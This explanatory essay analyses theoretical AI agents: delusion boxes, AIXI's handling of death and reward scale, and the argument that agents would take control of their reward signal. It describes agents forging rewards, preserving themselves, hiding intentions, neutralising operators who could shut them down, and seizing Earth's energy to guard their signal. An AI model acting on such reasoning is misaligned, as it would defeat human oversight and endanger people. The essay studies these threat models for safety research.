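The agent could do better still by setting an alarm. The box can run any program, so the agent could have it show 0 while the world looks normal and 1 when a threat appears. The agent would predict 0 every time and be wrong only when the alarm went off, so its forged observations would be almost perfectly predictable but could still alert it to threats. But it would first have to learn what threats look like, and the alarm would miss any kind the agent had not learned to recognise.

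### Goals that can succeed only once

Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeking agent also comes to resemble a survival agent, but this can hold only until it achieves its goal. The goal gives it 1 point at a single step and nothing afterwards, so all futures after that step are worth the same to it, whether or not its program is intact. If it can satisfy the goal with three forged observations, it needs its program intact for only three steps.

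The agent in the model, for which each step of delay halves the value of success, is also too impatient to take many precautions. Suppose the forgery takes three steps, and at each of them there is a probability p that the environment overwrites the program and spoils it. Starting at once is worth

(1 − p)³ × 1/8

If the agent could reach a perfectly safe place in one step and without risk, going there first would be worth 1/16. The detour is better only if (1 − p)³ < 1/2, so p must be above about 21%. If the safe place is two steps away, p must be above 37%. A more patient agent would accept a longer detour for a smaller gain in safety, but it would also have no reason to survive after the forgery.

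Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips has a reason to continue, because it can never be sure that it has counted correctly. The goal-seeking agent's goal concerns only its own observations. In the model, its history contains these observations, so it has nothing left to check.

### Why a creature that avoids surprise leaves the dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about a close relative of the prediction-seeking agent. According to the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an organism's sensations (s) are according to its model of the world (m):

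surprise = −log P(s | m)

An obvious objection to the theory is that a creature that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. *The Problems with Prediction* explains that this would be absurd because the creature would have no food and no opportunity to reproduce, so its kind would die out.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room provides unvarying sensations, but a creature whose model leads it to expect light and activity will find them surprising and leave. Similarly, someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty will be surprised, although there is little to see or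 hear. Animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain where such expectations come from. Natural selection can equip an animal with an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration, which the theory treats as a belief that these states are improbable. An animal in a dark room would soon be starving, which would be a very surprising state for it. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, answers a recent version of the dark-room objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, again arguing that surprise depends on the model. Lundh adds that people accept more surprise in the short term to have less of it later.

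Most of this reply does not carry over to the prediction-seeking agent. That agent starts with a preference for simple hypotheses and no inborn expectation of light, food or company, so a constant signal from the box suits it very well. The information theorist in Friston and colleagues' dialogue accepts the general point, arguing that an agent without a suitable interpretation of its senses would best reduce surprise by going to the nearest dark room and never moving again.

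Giving the agent an animal's expectations would not solve the problem either. An animal in a dark room still feels hungry, but a delusion box can falsify every sensation, including hunger. It could make the agent see a sunlit room and feel full while its body starved. Evolution would remove animals that deluded themselves this way, which helps explain why we don't meet them, but a designer could still build such an agent.

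However, the agent wants the predictable signal to continue, so it has a reason to secure its dark room before settling there.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) observed this kind of preparation in trained agents. In *SMiRL*, they rewarded each agent for being in states that were probable under a model of what it had seen so far in the episode. Most of their environments were ones where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In the game Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths. It did as well as an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

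The haunted house in the same study comes closest to Ring and Orseau's safe state. Enemies pursue the agent through a set of rooms, and only one room keeps them out. The doors on the way move between episodes, so the agent must accept more surprise at first to have much less later. Agents trained only to avoid surprise did not explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added bonus for exploration, they learned to search for the doors and reach it.

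These agents could not falsify what they saw, so they had to control their surroundings. Avoiding unusual states kept them alive without their needing to value survival itself, because a nearly full Tetris board and an exploding fireball are unusual sights. Berseth and colleagues also note that in a static environment, where little happens unless the agent acts, such an agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise. A delusion box could make any environment look static. The results do not show whether an agent with a delusion box would still learn to deal with threats the box hid.

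### Why the knowledge-seeker is not just a survivor

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, but it needs to keep its program. A simpleton would not choose actions it could learn from, so the agent has a reason to stop the environment from turning it into one. Ring and Orseau still argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent "cannot be reduced to a survival agent".

The argument uses a simpler agent that seeks surprise, scoring 1 whenever its observation differs from what it predicted. Assume that an agent whose program has changed sees only a predictable 0. Any surprise then shows that the original program is intact, so the agent must survive to achieve its goal. Survival alone is not enough, because the agent may be somewhere nothing unexpected happens.

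The difference affects what the agents do. Suppose a locked room is perfectly safe and perfectly predictable. Outside, each step carries a 1% risk of permanent replacement, and half of all observations are surprising. Over 100 steps, the survival agent expects 100 points inside and 63 outside, so it stays. The surprise-seeking agent expects 0 inside and about 31 outside, so it leaves. It will still avoid needless risks, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous", but neither the surprise-seeking agent nor the knowledge-seeking agent can achieve its goal by hiding forever.

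The knowledge-seeking agent has a slightly different stake in survival. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and those it has ruled out stay ruled out. If the environment overwrites its program, the agent keeps the utility of what it has already learned and loses only the utility of what it would have learned later. An agent that had ruled out every environment except the true one would have no further use for its program, though in a complex world it might never reach that point.

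Trained agents that seek novelty do not always protect themselves. Berseth and colleagues tested some on the same robot tasks, and these agents made the robot jump off the cliff and the pedestal, which produced more falls, and more varied ones. However, each episode started the robot afresh, so the agent could still see something new after a fall. In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment does not have to restore a program that it has overwritten.

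## How the reward scale decides whether the agent wants to live

In Ring and Orseau's model, an agent that loses its program keeps receiving observations, and its reward drops to 0 because the simpleton sets it there. A more ordinary death would stop the rewards altogether, and how an agent should score that is less obvious. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AIXI in effect scores it as 0, whatever scale the designers use for the other rewards. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if those rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best possible outcome if they run from −1 to 0.

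### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

AIXI, on which Ring and Orseau based their agents, judges each plan by its weighted average reward across all the programs that could be generating its observations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same starting weights. Other agents can still get more reward in some environments.

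Some of these programs stop producing output. A program might generate fifty observations and then run in a loop forever without generating another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to programs that predict the dial will show 20 next, 0.3 to programs that predict 19, and 0.2 to programs that produce nothing more. Its probabilities for the next observation then add up to only 0.8. Mathematicians call an assignment of this kind, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, a semimeasure. After a history h and an action a, the shortfall is

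L = 1 − Σ P(o | h, a)

which is 0.2 here.

Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If no observation arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again.

Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is 0 at every step. The conversion adds a special "death" observation, gives it the missing probability of 0.2, and repeats it forever with a reward of 0. This doesn't change the value of any plan, because a history adds nothing more to the total whether it stops or continues at 0. AIXI therefore plans as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody has written that number into it and it doesn't need an explicit concept of death.

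### Why subtracting 1 changes the decision

Suppose an agent looks 100 steps ahead and has three plans. The designers then subtract 1 from every reward.

| Plan | Total with rewards from 0 to 1 | Total after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Live for 100 steps at an average of 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| Live for 100 steps at an average of 0.4 | 40 | −60 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

The first two plans keep their order and are still 10 points apart, which is why such a shift normally makes no difference. But dying goes from the worst plan to the best, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. Each plan's new total is its old total minus the expected number of steps the agent will be alive, so the subtraction penalises long lives. Doubling every reward would not change the plans' order, since death would still be worth 0. Designers could remove the effect by adding an explicit death state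 and shifting its reward along with the others.

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works:

- **Theorem 7:** If no reward is negative, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. The proof assumes that at least one available action has a value other than 0. That value must be positive, so the action is better than dying.
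- **Theorem 8:** If every reward is negative and some action is certain to kill the agent immediately, the agent will take such an action. Every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

Neither theorem covers actions that are merely risky, but an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does. At each step, an agent can press a safe button that gives a reward of 1, or a risky button that gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the agent's history first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always pressing the safe button is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always pressing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe button. If the designers subtract 1 from both rewards, neither becomes negative, but the safe button is now worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent chooses the risky button.

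Engineers encounter the same effect when they train agents in episodes that can end early. Simulations of walking often end when the walker falls over. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that if the rewards are negative, falling over as soon as possible may be a good strategy. Engineers often add an "alive bonus" for every step before the episode ends. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive failed their tasks and ran every episode to the time limit. In a task with several ways to end an episode, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. These agents need not have had any idea of death, because training reinforced whatever prolonged or shortened the episode.

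### When the best forgery is worth no more than death

Suppose the thermostat's designers take away a point for each step at the wrong temperature and give nothing for the right one. The reward agent tapes the dial and scores 0 at every step, the best score available. It would also score 0 if someone switched it off, so it is indifferent to being switched off. A survival agent still prefers to stay on, because it scores 1 for each step in which its program is intact, so Ring and Orseau's equivalence between the two agents fails.

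| Range of rewards | Best forged reward | Value of death per step | What the forger prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | To live |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | 0 | To die |

Martin and colleagues do not analyse the tie in the middle row. Theorem 8 requires every reward to be negative, and they exclude cases where every action has value 0, because the agent then has nothing interesting to decide. But an agent that can forge a perfect score on this scale normally faces this tie.

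A small risk of failure is also enough to break the tie. If the tape has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and the agent loses a point when it slips, living yields an average of −0.01 per step and the agent would rather be dead. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same tape would yield an average of 0.99 per step, and the agent would still strongly prefer to live.

An agent that doesn't mind dying may still mind interference. If a technician peels off the tape and leaves the agent running, it starts losing points again. It therefore has a reason to keep the technician away from the dial, but not from the power switch. It could also avoid losing points by switching itself off, which might be easier than guarding the tape.

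All this assumes that rewards stop when the agent dies, but in Ring and Orseau's model they continue after the environment replaces the agent's program. If the designers subtracted 1 from those rewards too, the simpleton would receive −1 at every step, so the forger would lose one point per step if the environment replaced its program. The equivalence with the survival agent would then hold again.

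Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest making an agent's rewards negative as a safety device, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden act that a clever agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design.

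Self-deception is another problem for this proposal. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the agent can forge a constant 0 and has no need to die. A range from −2 to −1 would prevent this, but only if the reward channel cannot carry a higher number. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, tampering raised the reward far outside the range of ordinary play. An agent that could raise its reward that far would want to live, whatever range its designers had intended.

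### Why surviving makes the agent less cautious

AIXI can learn how dangerous its environment is only from the steps it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10% chance of death at each step and the other includes none. It first estimates the risk at 5% a step. Surviving a step is a little more likely if the world is safe, so each survival is evidence for safety. After 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The agent now estimates the risk at about 1% a step, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true and the risk is still 10%.

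Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They show in Theorem 10 that the agent's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky one, and the agent cannot learn from that. They show in Theorem 11 that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends to 0, however dangerous that path is. Both theorems assume that the true environment and its safe version are among the environments the agent considers. Theorem 11 also depends on AIXI's particular starting weights.

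The agent can still believe that some things would kill it. If it believes that stepping off a cliff is fatal and always stays away from the edge, it gets no evidence about the cliff and may keep believing this. It becomes overconfident only about the risks it regularly takes. A reward agent with a perfect forgery could therefore want very much to survive and still neglect a real danger, such as a power supply that has so far never failed.

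### Death or ignorance

In December 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* challenged the interpretation of the shortfall as death. In it, Cole Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. When a program in the mixture stops producing output, the world may have ended for the agent, or the program may just be a poor predictor that has run out of predictions. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death.

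On their alternative reading, the missing 0.2 of probability in the dial example could belong to any continuation. The agent considers every way of distributing it and judges each plan by the distribution that is worst for that plan. This calculation uses the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The agent therefore behaves exactly as Martin and colleagues describe. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, and the agent avoids the missing probability instead of seeking it. Shifting the scale then makes no difference, because every continuation, including the worst, shifts by the same amount.

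| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | The agent avoids it | The agent seeks it, unless it can forge a constant 0 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | The agent avoids it | The agent avoids it |
| Set aside, with the other probabilities scaled up to 1 | No effect | No effect |

The two readings can also disagree when all the rewards are positive. In the example with two buttons, the rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. The risky button then never does worse than the safe one. Always pressing it is worth 4/3 under this reading, compared with 2/3 under the other, so the agent chooses it.

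Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and note that treating the shortfall as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their argument still weakens the claim that AIXI's shortfall measures its chance of dying, and therefore the prediction that AIXI would become suicidal if its rewards were negative. It doesn't affect the arithmetic for agents whose rewards actually stop, such as the simulated walkers.

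For a self-deceiving agent, how we interpret the missing probability matters most when rewards run from −1 to 0. If it means death, an agent that forges a constant reward of 0 doesn't care whether it lives. If the agent instead assumes the worst reward, −1, it could lose one point per step, so it will try to avoid the shortfall in probability, much as a survival agent avoids death. But it will protect its hardware only if it connects hardware damage with that shortfall.

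### An agent that places itself outside the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anvil Problem*, argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

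Rob Bensinger develops the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then stops needs an extra rule for stopping, so some program that continues will always be simpler. He also doubts that engineers could train the agent to be careful by punishing it as it approached a cliff. The agent might work out that the punishments came from the engineers, and try going over the cliff once they had left.

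In a comment on the essay, Wyeth replies that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some programs run forever without producing further output. The probability of such an ending eventually approaches 0, but he argues that an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. This answers the claim that AIXI cannot represent death at all. Bensinger objects that a program that stops describes the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. That objection matters less for a reward maximiser, which doesn't care about a world in which it receives no reward.

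It is harder to show that AIXI would connect an anvil with the end of its observations. Wyeth reports Hutter's view that the problem will not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch its own body act and build a model of its hardware. Another commenter imagines one AIXI running on several machines in different places, which could learn from experience that it can no longer see or act where a machine has been destroyed. But neither the camera nor the loss of one machine would show the agent what happens when its last machine fails.

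In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano discusses how an agent may understand its hardware and still not care about it. In the worlds where the agent thinks its hardware determines its outputs, it believes it has no control, so it is indifferent to what it does. Its behaviour therefore depends on the other worlds it considers, where its hardware does not matter to it. Christiano adds that an approximate version of AIXI might escape the problem because its reasoning is imperfect.

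No computer program can reproduce AIXI exactly, so AIXI does not consider any environment that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that proofs that assume AIXI considers the true environment would not apply in such a case. Martin and colleagues' theorems about growing confidence make this assumption.

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations together, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. They prove that some sequences of actions would prevent it from learning even a world in which each reward equals the action just taken. A version adjusted so that its probabilities add up to 1 does learn any world without randomness. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that prevent learning, or whether it would learn to behave sensibly in reasonable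 environments.

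## Why protecting a perfect reward could take unlimited resources

An agent that forges a reward of 1 at every step has a reason to protect its reward signal if it would get 0 after losing control of it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable enough agent would never have enough protection and would end up taking the energy that people need to live. They also explain how an agent could come to care about its signal, whereas Ring and Orseau's models assume that it does.

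### A box, a camera and a slip of paper

The argument assumes we can already measure how good the world is, which is a hard problem. A magic box displays the answer as a number between 0 and 1, and the number is always right. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

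After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and at least three explanations fit it:

- The reward matches how good the world is.
- The reward matches the number on the display.
- The reward matches the number the camera sends.

Different explanations of where reward comes from have always matched the rewards observed so far, so past data cannot show which is right. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls an explanation "distal" if it places the source of reward far from the agent and "proximal" if it places it nearby. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes the same ambiguity for an agent with a human operator. The reward the operator gives and the reward stored in the computer explain the past equally well, provided that nobody has tampered with the memory.

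The agent can tell the explanations apart with a slip of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it holds a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward depended on the state of the world or on the display, it would have been 0.4, so the agent discards those two explanations and keeps the one about the camera.

The agent can only compare its predictions with the reward that reaches it, and that reward has always passed through the last link in the chain. If the agent breaks the chain anywhere, an explanation that names a link before the break fails, while one that names the last link still fits. No test could favor an earlier link over the last one, so an agent that investigates its reward carefully arrives at an input-based goal.

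One of Cohen's interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the reward is not simply whatever the camera sees, by holding slips of paper up to the camera during training and marking the resulting rewards as mistakes. Cohen replied that the agent would have to receive the mark too, for example through a button. It could then explain all its training by assuming that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought that enough corrections like this might make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people try.

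### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues need four assumptions to conclude that the agent would take over its reward signal, and two more to conclude that this would lead to a contest that people lose.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at guessing what produces its reward. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one new video game after another, fifty times each, and has to work out early in each game what scores. But he accepts that training can produce good behaviour on narrow tasks without any such reasoning, and critics doubt that trained agents pursue reward at all.

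2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Designers can break this assumption on purpose. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that considers its most credible models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. If the agent has never covered the camera, one of those models is likely to predict a bad result, so it leaves the camera alone.

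3. The agent does not start with a strong bias against the camera explanation. This is doubtful in simple settings. To a program that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a story about a planet, a computer and a memory cell. Cohen thinks the assumption fails there but is plausible for agents whose work already requires them to understand cameras and computers.

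4. Testing is cheap. It may not be if people are watching, because they might switch off an agent that covers its camera. It is also expensive for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards, since one wasted step is then a large share of everything it values.

5. Some actions open to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal. The reasoning is that if nobody can find a theoretical argument against an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action. This is the assumption with the least direct support, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is weak evidence that it can be done. Designers might also supply the missing argument by physically isolating the agent.

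6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. Against people, this is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". It says little about a rival AI of equal ability. Cohen expects two such agents to cooperate, since one comet defence would protect both their signals, and to leave people out. If designers rewarded one agent for thwarting the other, he expects the stand-off to collapse as soon as either gained an advantage.

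The assumptions about planning, bias and the reward lost by testing depend on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.5 a step, control of the signal would earn 1, and running a test means losing one step of honest reward. At γ = 0.9999, all future steps together count as much as 10,000 present ones, so control would add about 5,000 points. The test is then worth running if the camera explanation has a probability above 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. At γ = 0.9, the future counts as only 10 steps, and the probability has to be above 1 in 10.

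AIXI halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit in its program, so the patient agent would test a camera explanation up to 13 bits longer than its rival, and the impatient agent would test one up to 3 bits longer. Thirteen bits is less than two characters of ordinary text, and doubling the horizon raises these limits by only one bit. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, that the agent's model of the world already includes the camera in enough detail for the two explanations to be almost equally simple.

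### From the signal to the energy supply

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera. Like Ring and Orseau's reward agent, it can still plan, and its plans now concern anything that might remove the photograph, including people.

Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not settle for something smaller, such as sealing off its surroundings and holding up slips of paper. He answered, "But what if a comet comes?" They also suggested that the agent could alter its own code, or set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum. Cohen replied that this would never be enough, whatever the agent believed about the source of its reward, because people would notice and shut it down the next day. The agent would also have to stop anyone from ever overwriting the cell.

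A sensible agent would therefore wait before tampering with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it would first hide its intentions, preserve itself and gather enough power to tamper safely. Waiting would be worthwhile because successful tampering would give it the maximum reward at every step forever.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, argues that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the agent's camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera, but people need some of that energy to grow food.

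Bostrom had used similar reasoning ten years earlier. He argued that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet, would still have reason to harvest resources from elsewhere, because it could use them to build ever stronger defences around that volume. The same argument applies to a volume as small as a reward register.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the idea directly to reward. In a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of an AI told to maximise its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less. The AI seizes the reward circuit and fixes the signal at full strength, then takes control of all available resources to keep it there. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, meaning that an agent builds far more than its goal seems to require.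 In this example programmers write the goal into the AI, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' argument the agent works it out from experience.

### What a safer signal is worth

The value of protection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the agent receive 1 at every step while it controls the signal and 0 forever once it loses control, and let p be the chance of losing control at each step. The agent still has control after k steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and reward that far away counts γᵏ as much as reward now. The total is

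V = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose the agent can cut the risk of losing its reward signal from one in a thousand per step to one in a million. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.9999), this raises the value of its future from about 909 to 9,901, or from 9% to 99% of what a perfectly safe signal would be worth. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9), the value rises from 9.91 to 10.00, or from 99.1% to almost exactly 100%.

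The difference arises because, for small p, the bottom of the fraction is close to (1 − γ) + p, the sum of the agent's impatience and the risk. The far-sighted agent's impatience is one in ten thousand, so a risk of one in a thousand is ten times larger and accounts for most of what the agent stands to lose. The short-sighted agent's impatience is one in ten, a hundred times larger than the same risk.

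Defences also take time to build. If a fortress takes 100 steps, the far-sighted agent values its benefits at 99% of what they would be worth if it were ready at once, and the short-sighted agent values them at less than 0.003%. For the short-sighted agent, the delay reduces the fortress's value from 0.09 points to about two millionths of a point.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a matching result for agents that people can shut down. Such an agent gains by confronting people only if its γ is above a threshold. The analysis treats any gain below 5% as negligible. By that standard, the far-sighted agent's nearly elevenfold gain is a strong incentive and the short-sighted agent's 0.9% gain is no incentive, though an ideal maximiser would still take a 0.9% gain into account.

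How far-sighted an agent is depends on the length of its steps as well as on γ. At γ = 0.9999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as one now. Those 10,000 steps take less than three hours if the agent takes one every second, and about 27 years if it takes one a day.

### How far the agent would go

"Unlimited" could mean that more protection always has some value to the agent, or that the agent would give up anything to get more. The formula supports the first meaning only if the risk can always fall further, and it contradicts the second. With rewards between 0 and 1, the far-sighted agent's future is worth at most 10,000 points, and most of those come from the early improvements in protection.

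| Cut in the risk per step | Points gained at γ = 0.9999 | Chance of immediate total loss worth accepting at γ = 0.9999 | Points gained at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4,091 | 82% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 4,091 | 45% | 0.008 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 810 | 8% | 0.0008 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 89 | 0.9% | 0.00008 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 9 | 0.09% | 0.000008 |

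If each tenfold cut in risk takes ten times as much energy, the last row needs 10,000 times more new energy than the first and yields about 1/450 of the benefit. Cohen gave a more extreme example when he told Hear This Idea that an agent would act to cut the chance of losing its reward at some point in the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. Even if the agent valued all those years equally, the improvement would be worth at most eleven months of reward.

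An agent stops pursuing small gains only if something outweighs them, and forging its reward removes the most obvious thing that could. An agent that earns its reward by working gives up a day's reward if it spends the day building walls, but one that forges its reward keeps receiving its 1 while it builds, so it loses nothing it values. People feel that wasting energy is bad, but Cohen said it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent that only maximises reward.

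Acquiring resources may also take very little effort if the agent has the self-copying space probes that Bostrom describes. He argues that it might then keep improving its safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. Even an impatient agent might continue, because it would give almost no weight today to either the benefit or the effort of launching a probe in 100 million years. He adds that an agent without such efficient technology may not find acquiring resources worthwhile, and that one with powerful rivals may find the accessible resources already taken.

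Danger is a more serious limit than cost. The third column of the table shows the largest one-off chance of losing everything that the far-sighted agent should accept for each improvement. That chance is high at the start. If a single bid for control would cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, the agent should make the bid even with a 90% chance that it fails and ends the agent's reward at once. The short-sighted agent should refuse the same bid if the chance of failure is above 0.9%.

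Once the far-sighted agent is safe, it should become very cautious. If the remaining risk is one in a million per step, removing all of it would add only 1% to the agent's value, so any expansion with more than a 1% chance of disaster would be a mistake. Cohen acknowledged in the interview that when an agent is almost certain of its reward forever, doing things that nobody has done before becomes less attractive, because something might go wrong. He was explaining why the agent would not take its own computer apart, but the same reasoning applies to dismantling a planet for material, which nobody has done either.

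There may also be risks that energy can't reduce. If the agent's own programming carries a one in a million chance per step of a fatal error, thicker walls won't take the total risk below that. A larger fortress also has more parts that can fail, and running it might require other capable systems that could become a threat. Bostrom lists several reasons a dominant superintelligence might decide against a technology, including a risk to its own internal stability. The claim that more energy can *always* lower the risk is therefore an assumption about engineering, and the argument that the agent would take everything depends heavily on it.

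People could be in danger long before the agent reached that point. Someone who can cut the power usually threatens the signal more than a comet does, so dealing with that person would bring one of the large gains in the upper rows of the table. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) separates this motive for conflict from competition over physical resources. An agent may gain by influencing the people and systems that oversee it, even if it has all the energy it needs. Room to expand beyond Earth could ease a conflict over energy, but an operator would still have access to the reward channel.

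The case for some protection is therefore much stronger than the case for total consumption. A far-sighted agent that faces a real risk of shutdown would gain a lot from a backup power supply, a hidden copy of the channel or control over its operators. It would have reason to take the last of the world's energy only if the risk kept falling as it took more, it could take more while giving up almost nothing, and it had a way of taking that energy that was safer than leaving it alone.

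Designers might try to stop the process by giving the agent a goal it can fully meet. If it only has to be 95% sure of keeping its reward for the next 1,000 steps, it needs a risk below about 1 in 20,000 per step and gains nothing from reducing the risk further. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the agent would choose a modest way of becoming 95% sure. A takeover would also meet the target, and an agent indifferent between the two has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Danaher admits he does not know what to make of the exchange. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests short horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil as other ways to make large investments unattractive. Aversion to risk could discourage or encourage a takeover, since a cautious agent dislikes both a risky bid for control and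 a reward signal that somebody else can switch off.

### If the reward could keep growing

All these figures depend on there being a highest possible reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* calls the assumption that rewards lie within fixed limits "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning, and its own agent cannot represent a reward above 1. Once such an agent receives the highest reward, more resources can help protect that reward but can't increase it.

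However, if the agent values the size of the stored number and nothing caps it, the returns from more resources would not diminish. A register with n binary digits can hold numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each added digit roughly doubles the largest possible reward. The far-sighted agent, which gained less than 1% by cutting its risk from one in a million to one in ten million, would gain about 100% by adding a single digit of memory. Every piece of matter that could store another digit would therefore be worth having.

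A short horizon would no longer restrain the agent either. If it can add one binary digit per step, the reward doubles each time, while at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the reward's weight falls by only a tenth. Each step then counts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as much as the one before, so the agent cares most about the distant future. This holds as long as the risk of losing the signal is below about 44% per step. The discounted total also grows without limit, so the agent cannot rank two plans that both lead to endless growth.

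Whether a larger register would help the agent depends on what its goal refers to. If the agent's program reads only the first 64 digits, or reduces any larger number to 1, extra memory doesn't increase its reward. The agent could rewrite the program to read more digits, but if the program defines its goal, that would change the goal, and a reward of 1 is already perfect by its current goal. If the program is just another step between the world and the number the agent cares about, the agent has every reason to replace it with one that can read a longer number.

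## The argument that a self-deceiving agent would be idle

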